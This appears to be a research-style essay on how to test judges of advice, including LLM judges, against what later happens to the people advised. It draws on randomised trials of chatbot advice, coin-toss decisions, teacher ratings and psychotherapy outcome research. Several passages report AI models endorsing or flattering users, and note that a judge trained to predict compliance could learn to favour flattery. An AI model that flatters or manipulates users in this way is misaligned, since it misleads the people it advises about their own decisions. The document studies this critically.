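By majority vote, lay raters found only 18 (60%) of the 30 cases of endorsing that both experts had confirmed. They rated the personas as similarly helpful, at 2.73 out of 4 for no persona, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues conclude that helpfulness ratings have a blind spot for endorsing. The ratings did not reflect the difference in endorsing between the personas, but it is unclear why. Lay raters may have missed the endorsing, or noticed it and not minded, since people often like affirmation. The personas also differed only modestly in endorsing,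 so even raters who disliked it might have given them similar average ratings. With only 30 cases, the 95% interval for the 60% detection rate runs from 42% to 75%, so endorsing may be no harder to spot than reframing.

### Splitting good advice into parts

Narrow scores are easier to test than a single score for good advice. A researcher can add "They clearly don't respect you" to a reply and check that the endorsing score rises while the reframing score stays the same. People who disagree about what makes advice good may also accept the same measure of one part of it. A counsellor who thinks endorsing is a fault and a friend who thinks it is loyalty could both use the scores. Narrow qualities can still be hard to judge, as the experts' agreement of 0.40 shows.

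The parts can also leave out what matters most. None of the nine behaviours concerns whether the recommended action is sensible. The two replies about the job could get identical scores, and a kind, thoughtful reply that recommends resigning this afternoon could get the same scores as both.

More of a quality is not always better. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsing can be appropriate, for example when someone has treated the user unfairly. A judge that only describes replies cannot distinguish appropriate endorsement from flattery, and a model trained to endorse less might start to question people who are right.

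To choose between replies, someone has to combine the separate scores into one. Suppose one reply scores 3 for soothing and 1 for reframing, and another scores 1 and 2. With equal weights, the first wins by 4 to 3. If reframing counts three times as much, the second wins by 7 to 6. Factor analysis shows which behaviours occur together, but it cannot supply these weights, and the right weights may differ from person to person. Someone whose partner left this morning may need comfort first, while someone who has to sign a contract by Friday may first need a new perspective.

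## Following people up after they receive advice

Scores for soothing or reframing describe a reply, but not what happened to the person who read it. If good advice is advice that leaves people better off, the most direct way to test a judge is to give people advice and later check how they are doing.

### A randomised test of a judge

Suppose several thousand people with difficult decisions agree to take part in a trial.

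1. The researcher records how each person is doing and what they want from the decision.
2. A model or a counsellor writes two acceptable replies to each person's question.
3. The judge picks one, and the researcher keeps the choice secret.
4. A computer randomly gives each person either the reply the judge preferred or the one it rejected.
5. Months later, the researcher measures how everyone is doing and compares the averages of the two groups.

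Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should be similar in everything except the advice they received. Each group's outcomes therefore show roughly what would have happened to the other group if it had received the same advice. If people who received the replies the judge preferred do better by more than chance would explain, the judge's choices have some validity for that outcome.

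The same trial can test other judges. A second judge can read the saved pairs of replies later, without seeing the outcomes. The researcher then compares outcomes for people who happened to receive the reply it preferred with outcomes for those who received the other one. Only the pairs on which two judges disagree help show which judge is better, so if they agree on 80% of pairs, only 20% of the participants help with that comparison.

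Randomly assigning people to receive harmful advice, such as to resign this afternoon without a contract, would be irresponsible, so researchers can only use this test on pairs in which both replies are acceptable. They cannot test evaluators on these close choices by planting flaws in replies.

Researchers have run randomised experiments with AI advice, teachers, coin tosses and counselling. Each contains part of this design, but none randomly assigned people to receive either the reply a judge preferred or the one it rejected.

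### Why followers and non-followers are not comparable

Giving everyone the judge's preferred reply and comparing the people who followed it with those who didn't would cost less, but it wouldn't reliably show whether the advice helped. People choose whether to follow advice, and whatever leads them to follow it may also affect how they fare. Someone with savings and a patient partner is more likely to accept the job and live apart for a year, and would probably have coped better than most people anyway.

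Comparing people who followed advice with people who did not can be misleading, as a trial of AI advice by Luettgau and colleagues shows. Two to three weeks after talking to GPT-4o about a personal problem, people who said they had followed its advice had gained 0.11 more on a combined well-being score than people who had not. This may not mean the advice helped, because among participants who had only chatted about hobbies, those who followed the chatbot's suggestions had gained 0.17 more than those who did not. In both groups, followers also rated the advice about one point higher than non-followers did, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better.

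Following almost any suggestion may be good for people. Motivated people may also be the ones who both follow suggestions and improve, or some participants may have said what the researchers seemed to want to hear. The trial cannot separate these explanations because it did not randomise who followed the advice. A researcher testing a judge should therefore compare everyone who received a preferred reply with everyone who received a rejected one, whether or not they followed the advice.

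### How many people the test needs

The difference between the groups depends on both the judge's accuracy and how much the choice of reply matters. Suppose the better reply in each pair would leave people 0.1 standard deviations better off than the worse one, and the judge picks the better reply 75% of the time. The group given the judge's preferred replies then gets the better reply 75% of the time and the other group gets it 25% of the time, so the expected difference is 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.05 standard deviations.

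If d is the difference in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Difference between groups, in standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 |
| 0.025 | 25,090 |

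For the judge in the example, the trial would need about 12,540 people, or 6,270 per group, to complete the final survey. If only three-quarters of them act on what they read and the replies make no difference to the rest, the expected difference falls to 0.0375 and the trial needs about 11,150 per group. Measuring well-being beforehand and adjusting for it reduces the number needed, because it removes some of the variation between people. If the earlier and later scores correlate at 0.7, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, which gives about 3,200 per group in the original example.

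A result near zero would be hard to interpret even with enough people. The judge's choices might be no better than chance, or it might be choosing well between replies that affect people's lives in much the same way. Either way, using the judge to choose between such replies would do little to improve the measured outcome, which is useful to know when deciding whether to pay for it. But the result would not show how well the judge performs when the choice matters more.

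### The UK trial of AI advice

The first version of Luettgau and colleagues' trial had 2,302 participants and one model. The August 2026 version covers 6,474 UK adults, who each talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B or Gemini 3 Pro. 山下 (2026) reports in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, an article for the Japanese news site ITmedia, that between 74.6% and 79.3% of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the control group, who talked about hobbies. More than 65% followed the advice even when it was high-stakes.

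People who had discussed a problem felt worse straight after the conversation than those who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, that gap had closed, and getting advice had not improved well-being any more than talking about hobbies had.

In the first version, the difference in well-being at follow-up between the advice groups and the control group was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. This interval makes a large average benefit unlikely, but a benefit of 0.04 is still possible and could matter for something that hundreds of millions of people use.

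The trial had no group without a conversation. The hobby chatbot also gave suggestions, so the trial compares two kinds of chat and does not show how either compares with talking to a friend or to nobody. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice. Each had only one short conversation, and two to three weeks is too short to see the effects of most career or relationship decisions.

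The trial tests advice rather than a judge's choices, but its first version came close to testing those choices because it also randomly assigned the advising model's instructions. Some versions of the model were told to emphasise safety, some were told to give specific and actionable advice, and some were given the participant's personal details. Only the personal details affected well-being at follow-up, by 0.05, and even personalised advice was no better than talking about hobbies. A judge that scored actionable replies much higher than general ones would therefore be rewarding a quality that had no detectable effect on well-being in this trial. The judge might still be right by another standard, such as whether people achieved more of what they wanted.

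### What the trial implies for automatic graders

An automatic grader checked every message in the trial for harm. Whenever it flagged one, the system wrote a new message before the participant saw anything. The researchers judged the advice to be largely safe, and there was no widespread harm afterwards, but this does not establish that the grader works. Nobody received the replies it rejected, so the trial cannot show whether they would have hurt anyone.

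The reported rate of harmful messages also depends on the grader. The 0.09% in the first version came from a manual review of only the messages the grader had flagged. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. If the grader missed as many harmful messages as it caught, the true rate would be twice as high. For the August version, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on a personal website, gives a rate of 0.33% and a figure of 73 people who would have seen such a message.

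There are also reasons to discount the grader's 96% accuracy at separating safe from harmful replies. The experts whose ratings it learned from showed only slight to fair agreement, with kappas of 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject. Luettgau and colleagues left out the least consistent raters when setting the final grades, and removed replies that the remaining raters still graded very differently. This is a sensible way to get cleaner training data, but it means the 96% applies to replies that experts found relatively easy to grade.

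About 6% to 8% of participants in each condition got noticeably worse on short measures of depression or anxiety, and the rate was similar in the control group. This suggests that the messages that passed the filter did not cause widespread harm, but the trial could easily have missed harm to a few people. Passing the filter also did not indicate that a message would help.

### Student ratings at the Air Force Academy

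Students judge their teachers at the end of a course, much as users might judge advice at the end of a conversation. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, compared such judgments with what happened to the students afterwards. They used records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigned students to professors at random, so popular professors could not attract better students.

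The main analysis concerned introductory calculus, in which all students followed the same syllabus and sat the same exams. Each professor marked a particular exam question for every student, so a lenient professor could not raise the grades of their own class alone. Students then had to take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering, again with randomly assigned professors, whether or not they had enjoyed calculus.

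Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor raised grades in calculus and in the later courses. In both cases, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised grades by about 0.05 standard deviations. But the professors who did best on one measure were not those who did best on the other. Professors' rank in student ratings correlated at 0.36 with their rank for raising calculus grades and at −0.31 with their rank for raising later grades. The professor who ranked last for later grades ranked sixth in student ratings.

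Students of more experienced professors did worse in calculus but better afterwards. One explanation is that newer professors stuck closely to the material in the exam, which they had seen in advance, while experienced ones taught a broader understanding. Carrell and West also suggest that students who got a poor grade in calculus may have worked harder later to make up for it. If so, some professors seemed to teach deep understanding only because poor grades had led their students to work harder.

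The evidence for the negative correlations is weaker than it looks. Professors' rankings on the two effects correlated at −0.68, but the statistical model behind the rankings implies a correlation of only about −0.15 between the effects themselves, and the data are also compatible with zero or a positive correlation. It seems safer to conclude that students' ratings were a poor guide to later learning than that higher ratings reliably predicted less of it. The evidence also comes from one subject at one military academy.

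Anyone with access to similar records could test a judge of advice this way. For example, if a counselling service assigns clients to counsellors at random, a researcher can check whether clients do better with the counsellors whose replies the judge scores highest. This tests how well the judge ranks counsellors rather than individual replies, but it doesn't change the advice anyone receives.

### Letting a coin decide

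Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, randomised the recommendation. He set up a website where undecided people answered some questions about their decision, tossed a virtual coin, and received a recommendation based on the toss, either to make a change or to keep things as they were. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. The most popular of the important questions was "Should I quit my job?", with 2,186 tosses.

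Levitt surveyed people again after two and six months. On important decisions, about 56% had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. People whose toss favored a change were therefore about 12 percentage points more likely to make one than people whose toss favored no change. They were also happier, on average, six months later.

People who made a change were happier than those who did not, but the two groups differed in many other ways, so Levitt compared the two coin groups instead. He divided the difference in their average happiness by the difference in the share of each group that changed. Suppose the group told to change was 0.1 points happier on a ten-point scale, and only 12% of them had changed because of the coin. Those people must have gained an average of 0.1 / 0.12 ≈ 0.83 points to produce that difference.

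This calculation assumes that the coin affected happiness only by affecting whether people made the change. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, some people felt guilty about ignoring the coin. Dividing by 0.12 also multiplies any bias by about eight. Missing answers could cause bias, because completed surveys fell from 13,935 at two months to 8,159 at six, and people whose change had gone badly may have been less willing to reply. Levitt examined such biases and thought they probably exaggerated the coin's influence on decisions, but he saw less reason to expect a strong bias in the effect on happiness. The participants may not resemble other people, because many followed the *Freakonomics* podcast or blog, and they were willing to let a coin help make decisions such as whether to leave a partner.

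Levitt's participants do resemble people who ask for advice in that they were undecided. A study of everyone who quits a job would include many people for whom the choice was obvious. Levitt's result suggests that people who could go either way may be too cautious. If that is also true of people who consult chatbots, a judge that routinely prefers the more cautious reply would, on average, choose advice that leaves them less happy. Delaying a change is different from deciding against it, though, and the study did not test whether a person should first ask the employer about remote work.

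### Thirty years after the Cambridge-Somerville programme

A follow-up after two to three weeks, or even six months, may be too early to show that help did harm. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study began in Massachusetts in the 1930s as an attempt to keep boys out of crime. The organisers matched 506 boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. Counsellors visited the chosen boys and their families about twice a month, for an average of about five years. Many of these boys also received tutoring, medical care or trips to summer camp.

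The criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all of them in the 1970s and described the results in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978). About two-thirds of the counselled men who answered her questionnaire said the programme had helped them, and some believed it had saved them from a life of crime. But just as many men in the counselled group as in the control group had criminal convictions as adults. Among men with a criminal record, 78% of the counselled group had committed more than one crime, compared with 67% of the control group. Counselled men were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and those who had died tended to have died younger.

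The men who praised the programme may have been sincere. They knew that someone had cared about them and that their lives had turned out tolerably well, but they could not know how they would have fared without a counsellor. McCord could estimate that from how the other boy in each pair had fared.

The evidence that the programme did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so a few differences could be due to luck, and little more than half of the men returned the questionnaire. Welsh, Zane and colleagues tracked deaths among the participants for another four decades and found no difference in mortality between the groups. McCord and other researchers later linked much of the harm to boys who went more than once to summer camp, where they may have encouraged each other to misbehave. The counsellors' advice may therefore have been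 harmless, or even good. With about 250 boys in each group, the study had 80% power only for differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed modest benefits.

### Which outcome, when and for whom

Because a judge can do well by one criterion and badly by another, the choice of outcome can decide the result of a trial. If a researcher measures 20 outcomes and reports whichever favours the judge, a useless judge will often look good. The researcher should therefore choose the main outcome before the trial begins and explain why it matters to the people involved. (Outcome questionnaires have faults of their own.)

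The timing of a follow-up survey can affect which reply looks better. Three weeks after the trial begins, someone who accepted the job may be living in a half-empty flat, while someone who delayed has not yet had to give anything up. After a year, the first person may have made friends and the second may regret missing an opportunity. A single early survey would favour the advice to delay, and one at twelve months might reverse the result. Surveying everyone several times reveals such patterns, but someone still has to decide how much a bad first month counts against a good second year.

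Most trials also follow only the person who asked. Suppose the advice to accept raises that person's well-being by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers the partner's by 0.3. A judge that prefers this advice would pass in a trial that surveyed only the people who asked, but fail in one that gave both partners equal weight. Levitt invited participants to name a friend or relative for the follow-up surveys, and about 30% did, but he used these surveys to check what the participant had done and how the participant felt. When a participant followed the coin toss and ended a relationship, nobody measured the former partner's happiness. For decisions that affect a household, researchers could recruit both partners, although people who want private advice about a relationship may then refuse to take part.

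### Early indicators in place of late outcomes

Waiting years to validate a judge is impractical when developers replace their models every few months. Researchers therefore look for early indicators, which are measured soon after the advice and stand in for later outcomes. Medical researchers call them surrogate endpoints.

For an early indicator to work, a change in the advice that improves the indicator must also improve the later outcome, by an amount that the indicator predicts. An indicator can fail this test even if it predicts the outcome from person to person. Students who do well in calculus presumably tend to do well in engineering too, because able students do well in both, yet the professors who raised calculus grades were not the ones who raised later grades.

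A medical treatment can improve an early indicator and still increase deaths. After a heart attack, people with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but they also affected the heart in other ways.

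Several convenient indicators of good advice look doubtful for similar reasons, including the user's mood at the end of the conversation and how convincing they find the adviser. In the UK trial, participants who chatted about hobbies ended the conversation in a better mood than the others, but the difference had disappeared a few weeks later. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked to an AI or a human adviser about how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing, but the two groups' donation decisions did not differ.

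Whether people follow the advice is closer to the outcome, since advice that everyone ignores rarely helps. People also use some judgement about which advice to follow. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. But in the UK trial, people followed personal advice more often than hobby suggestions and did not end up better off. An exploratory analysis in the first version also found that people were more likely to follow advice when the model had flattered them more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a judge trained to predict compliance could learn to favour flattery.

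Experts can also forecast the outcome of advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters with experience of giving advice ranked replies by their likely long-term benefit, without knowing who had written them. Asking about long-term benefit is better than asking which reply they liked, because a later trial could check their forecasts, though no one has yet done so.

Indicators that record a step towards the outcome seem more promising. For the job offer, a researcher might ask after a month whether the person had found out about remote work, talked to their partner about how long they could live apart, and avoided resigning before the contract arrived. A reply can't bring these about just by being pleasant. But the choice of indicators depends on a theory of what makes such decisions go well, which could be wrong.

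Some early indicators have predicted long-term effects. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combined several short-term measures of employment after a job-training programme in California. They used the first year and a half of data to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, and could check the estimate against later data that already existed. Researchers could do the same for advice by running a few long trials that collect both early indicators and late outcomes. In shorter trials of new judges, they could then use whichever indicators had predicted the differences in late outcomes between groups. They would have to repeat the long trials from time to time, because an indicator, like a judge, can become unreliable once developers train models to score well on it.

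## How ratings of counselling compare with client outcomes

Research on counselling is the closest human precedent for checking evaluators of advice against outcomes. For decades, researchers have recorded sessions, had trained observers score them, and separately measured whether the clients got better.

The observers usually follow a manual that explains what each score means. In the most careful studies, at least two of them score a random sample of sessions from different phases of the therapy. They may score adherence, which is how far the therapist used the therapy's prescribed methods, or competence, which is how skilfully the therapist used them. Competence is closer to what a judge of advice assesses. Evidence of progress comes from questionnaires that clients fill in before and after therapy, or from interviewers who have not seen the sessions.

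### Rated competence and clients' progress

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, combined 17 findings on competence and 32 on adherence. The average correlation with outcome was 0.07 for competence and 0.02 for adherence, and neither differed reliably from zero. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, reviewed 62 studies and found a higher correlation for competence, 0.17, but again no reliable correlation for adherence. They also describe a 2014 analysis by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues of seven studies of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which competence correlated with outcome at 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression.

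These correlations are easier to interpret when converted into how often a guess between two clients would be right. Suppose we pick two clients at random and guess that the one whose therapist got the higher rating improved more. If ratings and outcomes follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the probability that the guess is right is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

| Ratings of competence | Correlation with outcome | Correct guesses |
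|---|---|---|
| All therapies, Webb and colleagues | 0.07 | 52% |
| All therapies, Power and colleagues | 0.17 | 55% |
| All therapies, allowing for differences between therapists | 0.03 | 51% |
| CBT, all outcomes | 0.24 | 58% |
| CBT, depression | 0.38 | 62% |

The third row comes from seven studies that allowed for some therapists getting better results than others. If a therapist's warmth both helps clients and impresses observers, competence ratings will correlate with outcomes even if the rated techniques do nothing. Allowing for differences between therapists reduces this problem. But the 95% interval for their correlation of 0.03 runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so these studies do not show that the 0.17 is wrong. Power and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 in three studies of "integrity" that made the same allowance. Integrity usually combines adherence and competence, although researchers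 defined it in different ways.

Ratings may predict client outcomes better at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study by Branson and colleagues that found no consistent relationship between competence and outcome, although clients of the most competent 10% of therapists did better and clients of the least competent 10% did worst. A judge whose ratings followed this pattern could help a service identify its weakest counsellors but would be little use for choosing between two ordinary ones.

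### Why the correlations are low

Random error in the ratings partly explains the weak correlations. If competence ratings had a reliability of only 0.40 and outcome measures 0.80, correcting for attenuation would raise the correlation of 0.07 to 0.12 and the correlation of 0.17 to 0.30. Observers also score only about a third of sessions on average, so they can miss the session that most affected the outcome.

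Another reason is that therapists in these studies tend to be similar in competence. Researchers select, train and supervise them, partly so that they deliver the same treatment. If competence correlated with outcome at 0.30 among therapists in general, but therapists in a trial varied half as much in competence, the correlation in the trial would be about 0.16. Power and colleagues therefore suspect that competence matters more in routine care.

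In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024) tested whether patients improved more with more competent therapists at two clinics in Stockholm. They rated 29 therapists' competence in role-plays with a standardised patient and measured the progress of 85 real patients. The patients improved substantially, but therapists' competence did not predict who improved more. This is weak evidence against a relationship, because a sample of 85 patients gives 80% power only for correlations of about 0.30 or more. A relationship may also have been harder to detect because the therapists had similar training and 76% of them passed the usual threshold for competence.

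Clients also affect how competent their therapists look. Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012), in *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, point out that cooperative clients can make a therapist appear skilful and are more likely to get better. This would make the correlation between rated competence and outcome too high. The correlation could instead be too low if a therapist tries every technique with a client who is struggling, while another client recovers with little help. Observers might then see the most skilled work with the clients who improve least.

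Sticking to a treatment method can also be a mistake with some clients. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) describes a study in which adherence predicted worse outcomes for clients with low motivation but was unrelated to outcomes for highly motivated ones. An observer who gives points for following the manual would not credit a therapist's good decision to depart from it.

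Finally, observers may be scoring the wrong skills. Ginzburg and colleagues used a scale written for one treatment of social anxiety, with items such as how well the therapist chose strategies for changing a client's fears about social situations. For each of 34 patients, two raters independently scored the same two sessions, and other assessors judged the outcomes. Competence predicted outcome strongly, with standardised effects of 0.79 and 0.59 on two measures. This is the best result for competence ratings among these studies, and it suggests that specific criteria may work better than general ones. But only ten therapists treated the 34 patients, and Ginzburg and colleagues did not control for the therapists' warmth or the patients' motivation.

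The average correlations between ratings and outcomes are low, so an observer's rating of a session is a poor guide to how that client will do. Skill may still matter, because noisy measurement and small differences in skill between therapists could plausibly hide a moderate relationship.

### The working alliance and interpersonal skill

The working alliance is the bond between client and therapist, together with their agreement on the goals of therapy and how to pursue them. Bergvall and colleagues cite an analysis of 72 CBT studies in which the alliance correlated with outcome at 0.20. This correlation is slightly lower than the 0.24 for competence in CBT, but it is based on far more studies.

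Ratings of a therapist's competence overlap with ratings of the alliance, the working relationship between therapist and client. Webb and colleagues found higher correlations between competence and outcome in studies that did not control for the alliance, so observers may partly be giving credit for a good relationship. Alliance ratings may predict outcomes partly because clients who are already improving like their therapist more as a result. When the client rates both the alliance and the outcome, a tendency to answer questionnaires positively can also raise the correlation.

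Timothy Anderson and colleagues (2009) avoided some of these problems in *Therapist effects* by using a performance test. Therapists watched videos of difficult moments with clients and responded as they would in a session. Raters scored the responses for qualities such as warmth, empathy and persuasiveness. The study covered 25 therapists who had seen 1,141 clients at a university counselling centre. Clients of the higher-scoring therapists improved more. The therapists' own reports of their social skills did not explain the differences in outcome.

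Every therapist in this test faced the same clients, so an easy caseload could not raise anyone's score. The test also focused on difficult moments, when differences in skill are probably easiest to see. Both features make it a useful model for testing human advisers, who could all answer the same message about the job offer. However, 25 therapists is a small sample for a claim about what makes therapists effective, and the test ranks therapists rather than individual replies.

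### Predicting which clients will get worse

Therapists also judge their own work, and they seem poor at noticing when it is failing. Hannan and colleagues (2005), in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, compared therapists' predictions with those of a statistical method. Michael Lambert, who helped develop the method and the questionnaire behind it, gives a fuller account of the study in *Presidential address* (2007).

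For three weeks, 40 therapists, half of them trainees, predicted after each session whether the client would leave therapy worse off. They knew the purpose of the study, which questionnaire would determine the result, and that about 8% of clients were likely to get worse. They predicted that only three of their 550 clients would get worse. In fact 40 did, including one of the three they had identified.

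The therapists' predictions were right for 509 of the 550 clients, or 92.5%, but predicting that nobody would get worse would have been right for 510.

The therapists also said after each session whether the client was worse than at the start of therapy. They correctly identified 16 clients who were worse but did not treat this as a warning about the final outcome. Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, found that therapists' notes also often failed to mention deterioration. Only 15 of the notes from 70 sessions mentioned any deterioration, although the client's score had become reliably worse before each session. Even when scores had worsened sharply since the previous session, the notes mentioned it in only 13 of 41 cases. Some therapists may have noticed without writing it down, but that is unlikely to explain so many omissions.

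The statistical method identified 77% of the clients who got worse in the same three weeks, or about 31 of the 40, but it also produced what Lambert calls "numerous" false alarms. Drawing on several studies, he reports that the method typically identifies about 88% of clients who get worse, and that about one alarm in five is correct. If 80 of 1,000 clients get worse, this means roughly 70 correct alarms, 280 false ones and ten missed cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the therapist responds to an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if the therapist only asks how things are going, but much more if the therapist ends a treatment that was working.

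The method had an advantage over the therapists because the same questionnaire supplied both the warning and the final result. A client who tends to answer gloomily could trigger a warning and then count as a failure for the same reason. Lambert acknowledges that a fairer test would use several outcome measures from different sources.

### How therapists use progress questionnaires

The questionnaire in these studies, the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), covers symptoms, relationships, work and satisfaction with life. Clients fill it in before each session, which takes five to ten minutes. A higher total means more distress.

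1. Software compares the client's score with the usual course of clients who started at a similar level. Lambert's team estimated these courses from 11,492 patients.
2. If the client is doing about as well as expected, the therapist sees a green message. A yellow message means that the client is doing worse than expected, and a red one means that therapy may be heading for failure.
3. After a warning, the therapist can discuss it with the client, look for problems in their relationship or change the treatment. Some versions of the system include a guide to help with this.

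Lambert combined five controlled studies of this feedback, four of which assigned clients at random. Among clients who triggered a warning, 20% ended therapy worse off when their therapist did not see the warning, and 15% when the therapist saw it. The figure was 12% when both therapist and client received feedback, and 8% when the therapist also had the problem-solving guide.

This is good evidence that alarms can be useful even when most are false. But therapists who see questionnaire scores every week may start to focus on what the questionnaire measures, and these studies used the same questionnaire to decide who had improved. The evidence would be more convincing if they had also measured clients' progress independently.

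### The reliable change index

A questionnaire score can rise because of random error, so researchers need a rule for deciding when a client has really changed. Most use the reliable change index, which divides the change in a client's score by the amount of change that measurement error typically produces:

reliable change index = (later score − earlier score) / (SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability)))

SD is the standard deviation of scores between people. The 2 is there because both scores contain error. On the OQ-45, an index above 1.96 means the client has reliably deteriorated, and one below −1.96 means the client has reliably improved.

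Suppose a client's score rises from 70 to 86 and the SD is 19. Lambert gives a reliability of 0.93, based on how consistently people answer the items in one sitting. The typical error in a change is then 19 × √(2 × 0.07) ≈ 7.1, so the index is 16 / 7.1 ≈ 2.25, and the client has reliably deteriorated. The smallest reliable change is 1.96 × 7.1 ≈ 14 points, the threshold Lambert's team uses.

Lambert also gives a reliability of 0.84, based on people who took the questionnaire twice without treatment. At that reliability, the typical error is about 10.7 points and the threshold for reliable change rises to 21 points. The same client's index is then only 1.49, so the client no longer counts as reliably changed. The higher threshold also allows for ordinary ups and downs between two dates. A researcher's choice of reliability can therefore change how many failures a judge should have predicted.

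The index still misclassifies some clients because of random error. If 200 clients do not really change, about five will seem to have reliably deteriorated and another five to have reliably improved. The index also can't show what caused a change. Someone whose partner leaves halfway through therapy may get much worse despite excellent counselling.

### When clients and their questionnaires disagree

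An outcome questionnaire also depends on judgment. The person filling it in has to decide what "often" means and how this month compares with other months, and the designer has already decided which parts of life to measure.

McLeod and colleagues compared such scores with what clients said in interviews. Their 50 participants, aged 13 to 16, had received up to ten weeks of counselling at English schools. They completed the Young Person's CORE, a ten-item questionnaire about distress, before counselling and again after 6, 12 and 24 weeks. Usually about a month after counselling ended, interviewers who were not therapists asked them what had helped, what had not, and what had changed as a result. Three raters then scored each interview from 1 to 10 for how helpful the counselling seemed to have been.

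The raters agreed closely, and their average rating had a reliability of 0.94. But their helpfulness ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with improvement in distress after 12 weeks, which was not statistically significant, and −0.08 after 24 weeks.

| | Helpfulness at or above the median | Helpfulness below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable improvement on the questionnaire | 10 | 6 (38%) |
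| No reliable improvement | 16 (47%) | 18 |

The two measures therefore disagreed on 22 of the 50 young people, or 44%. If the measures were unrelated, we would expect them to disagree on 51% of them. Cohen's kappa for the table is only 0.13.

Some of these mismatches are smaller than they look. The median helpfulness score was 7.3, so a young person whose interview was scored 7 fell below the median even though the counselling had apparently helped a good deal. A young person could also improve by seven points on the questionnaire and still miss the threshold for reliable change, which was between 7.4 and 8.3 points depending on age and sex. The correlation of 0.14 doesn't depend on these cut-offs, but its 95% interval is −0.14 to 0.40, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

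The raters' close agreement also deserves somewhat less weight because one of them had summarised all the interviews and written the codebook that the others used. The others may therefore have shared that rater's interpretation. None of the participants gave their own overall helpfulness score.

Helpfulness was more closely related to satisfaction with the counselling (0.45), the counsellor's empathy (0.42) and progress towards goals that the young people had set themselves (about 0.30). McLeod and colleagues take this as evidence that the interviews measured something real. They suggest that the interviews and the satisfaction survey asked about the counselling, while the distress questionnaire also reflected everything else in a teenager's life. That is plausible, but young people who liked their counsellor might also have praised the counselling in every answer, even if it hadn't helped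 them. Men's praise for the Cambridge-Somerville programme shows why gratitude is weak evidence of benefit.

### How therapy can change the answers

Therapy can also change how a client understands the questions, an effect researchers call response shift. Suppose a client rates their anxiety at 2 out of 4 before therapy because they have been tense for so long that it seems normal. In therapy they learn to recognise their anxiety and realise that the earlier rating should have been 4. If they now answer 3, their score has worsened by one point, although by their new standard they have improved by one.

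The shift can be in what clients think a problem includes, as well as in how severe they think it is. Someone might start therapy thinking that depression means crying, and later count avoiding friends as a symptom too. Other clients present themselves as well adjusted at first, then admit to more distress as they come to trust the therapist. In all these cases, successful therapy can make the scores worse.

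Researchers can ask clients at the end of therapy how bad their problems were at the start, so that clients rate both points by the same standard. But memory is unreliable, and people who have spent months in therapy may want to believe it worked. Their accounts can therefore overstate the improvement even when a comparison of early and late scores understates it.

*The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* (Bloch-Elkouby, Eubanks and colleagues, 2019) describes a 60-year-old man who reliably deteriorated on two questionnaires during 30 sessions of CBT. Yet his therapist had worked skilfully, and the man was very satisfied with the treatment and thought he had got worse because it was ending. As in Strupp and Hadley's model, whether the treatment went well depends on whose standard one uses, but there is also a factual question about why his scores worsened.

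Questionnaires can also miss deterioration. In *Deterioration in mental health* (Låver, McAleavey and colleagues, 2026), 15 patients in Norway described getting worse as more than an increase in symptoms. They found it exhausting to stay on guard against a relapse, and some hid their difficulties from other people or from themselves. A patient's score could stay the same even as it took more effort to avoid a relapse.

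### What carries over to written advice

Developers often validate an LLM judge by comparing its scores with those of experienced counsellors. Research on therapy suggests that a judge that agrees closely with counsellors may still predict client outcomes poorly. Suppose the judge's scores correlate at 0.90 with the counsellors' scores, which correlate at 0.17 with outcomes. If the judge's scores are related to outcomes only through what they share with the counsellors' scores, their correlation with outcomes will be 0.90 × 0.17 ≈ 0.15. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.58.

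The exact correlations from therapy do not carry over. Replies from different models and people may vary more in quality than sessions by trained therapists, which would make good ones easier to identify. But one reply is a much smaller intervention than months of therapy, so even a large difference in quality might hardly affect someone's life. A single reply also leaves little room for a working alliance, though a person who consults the same chatbot every day may form something like one.

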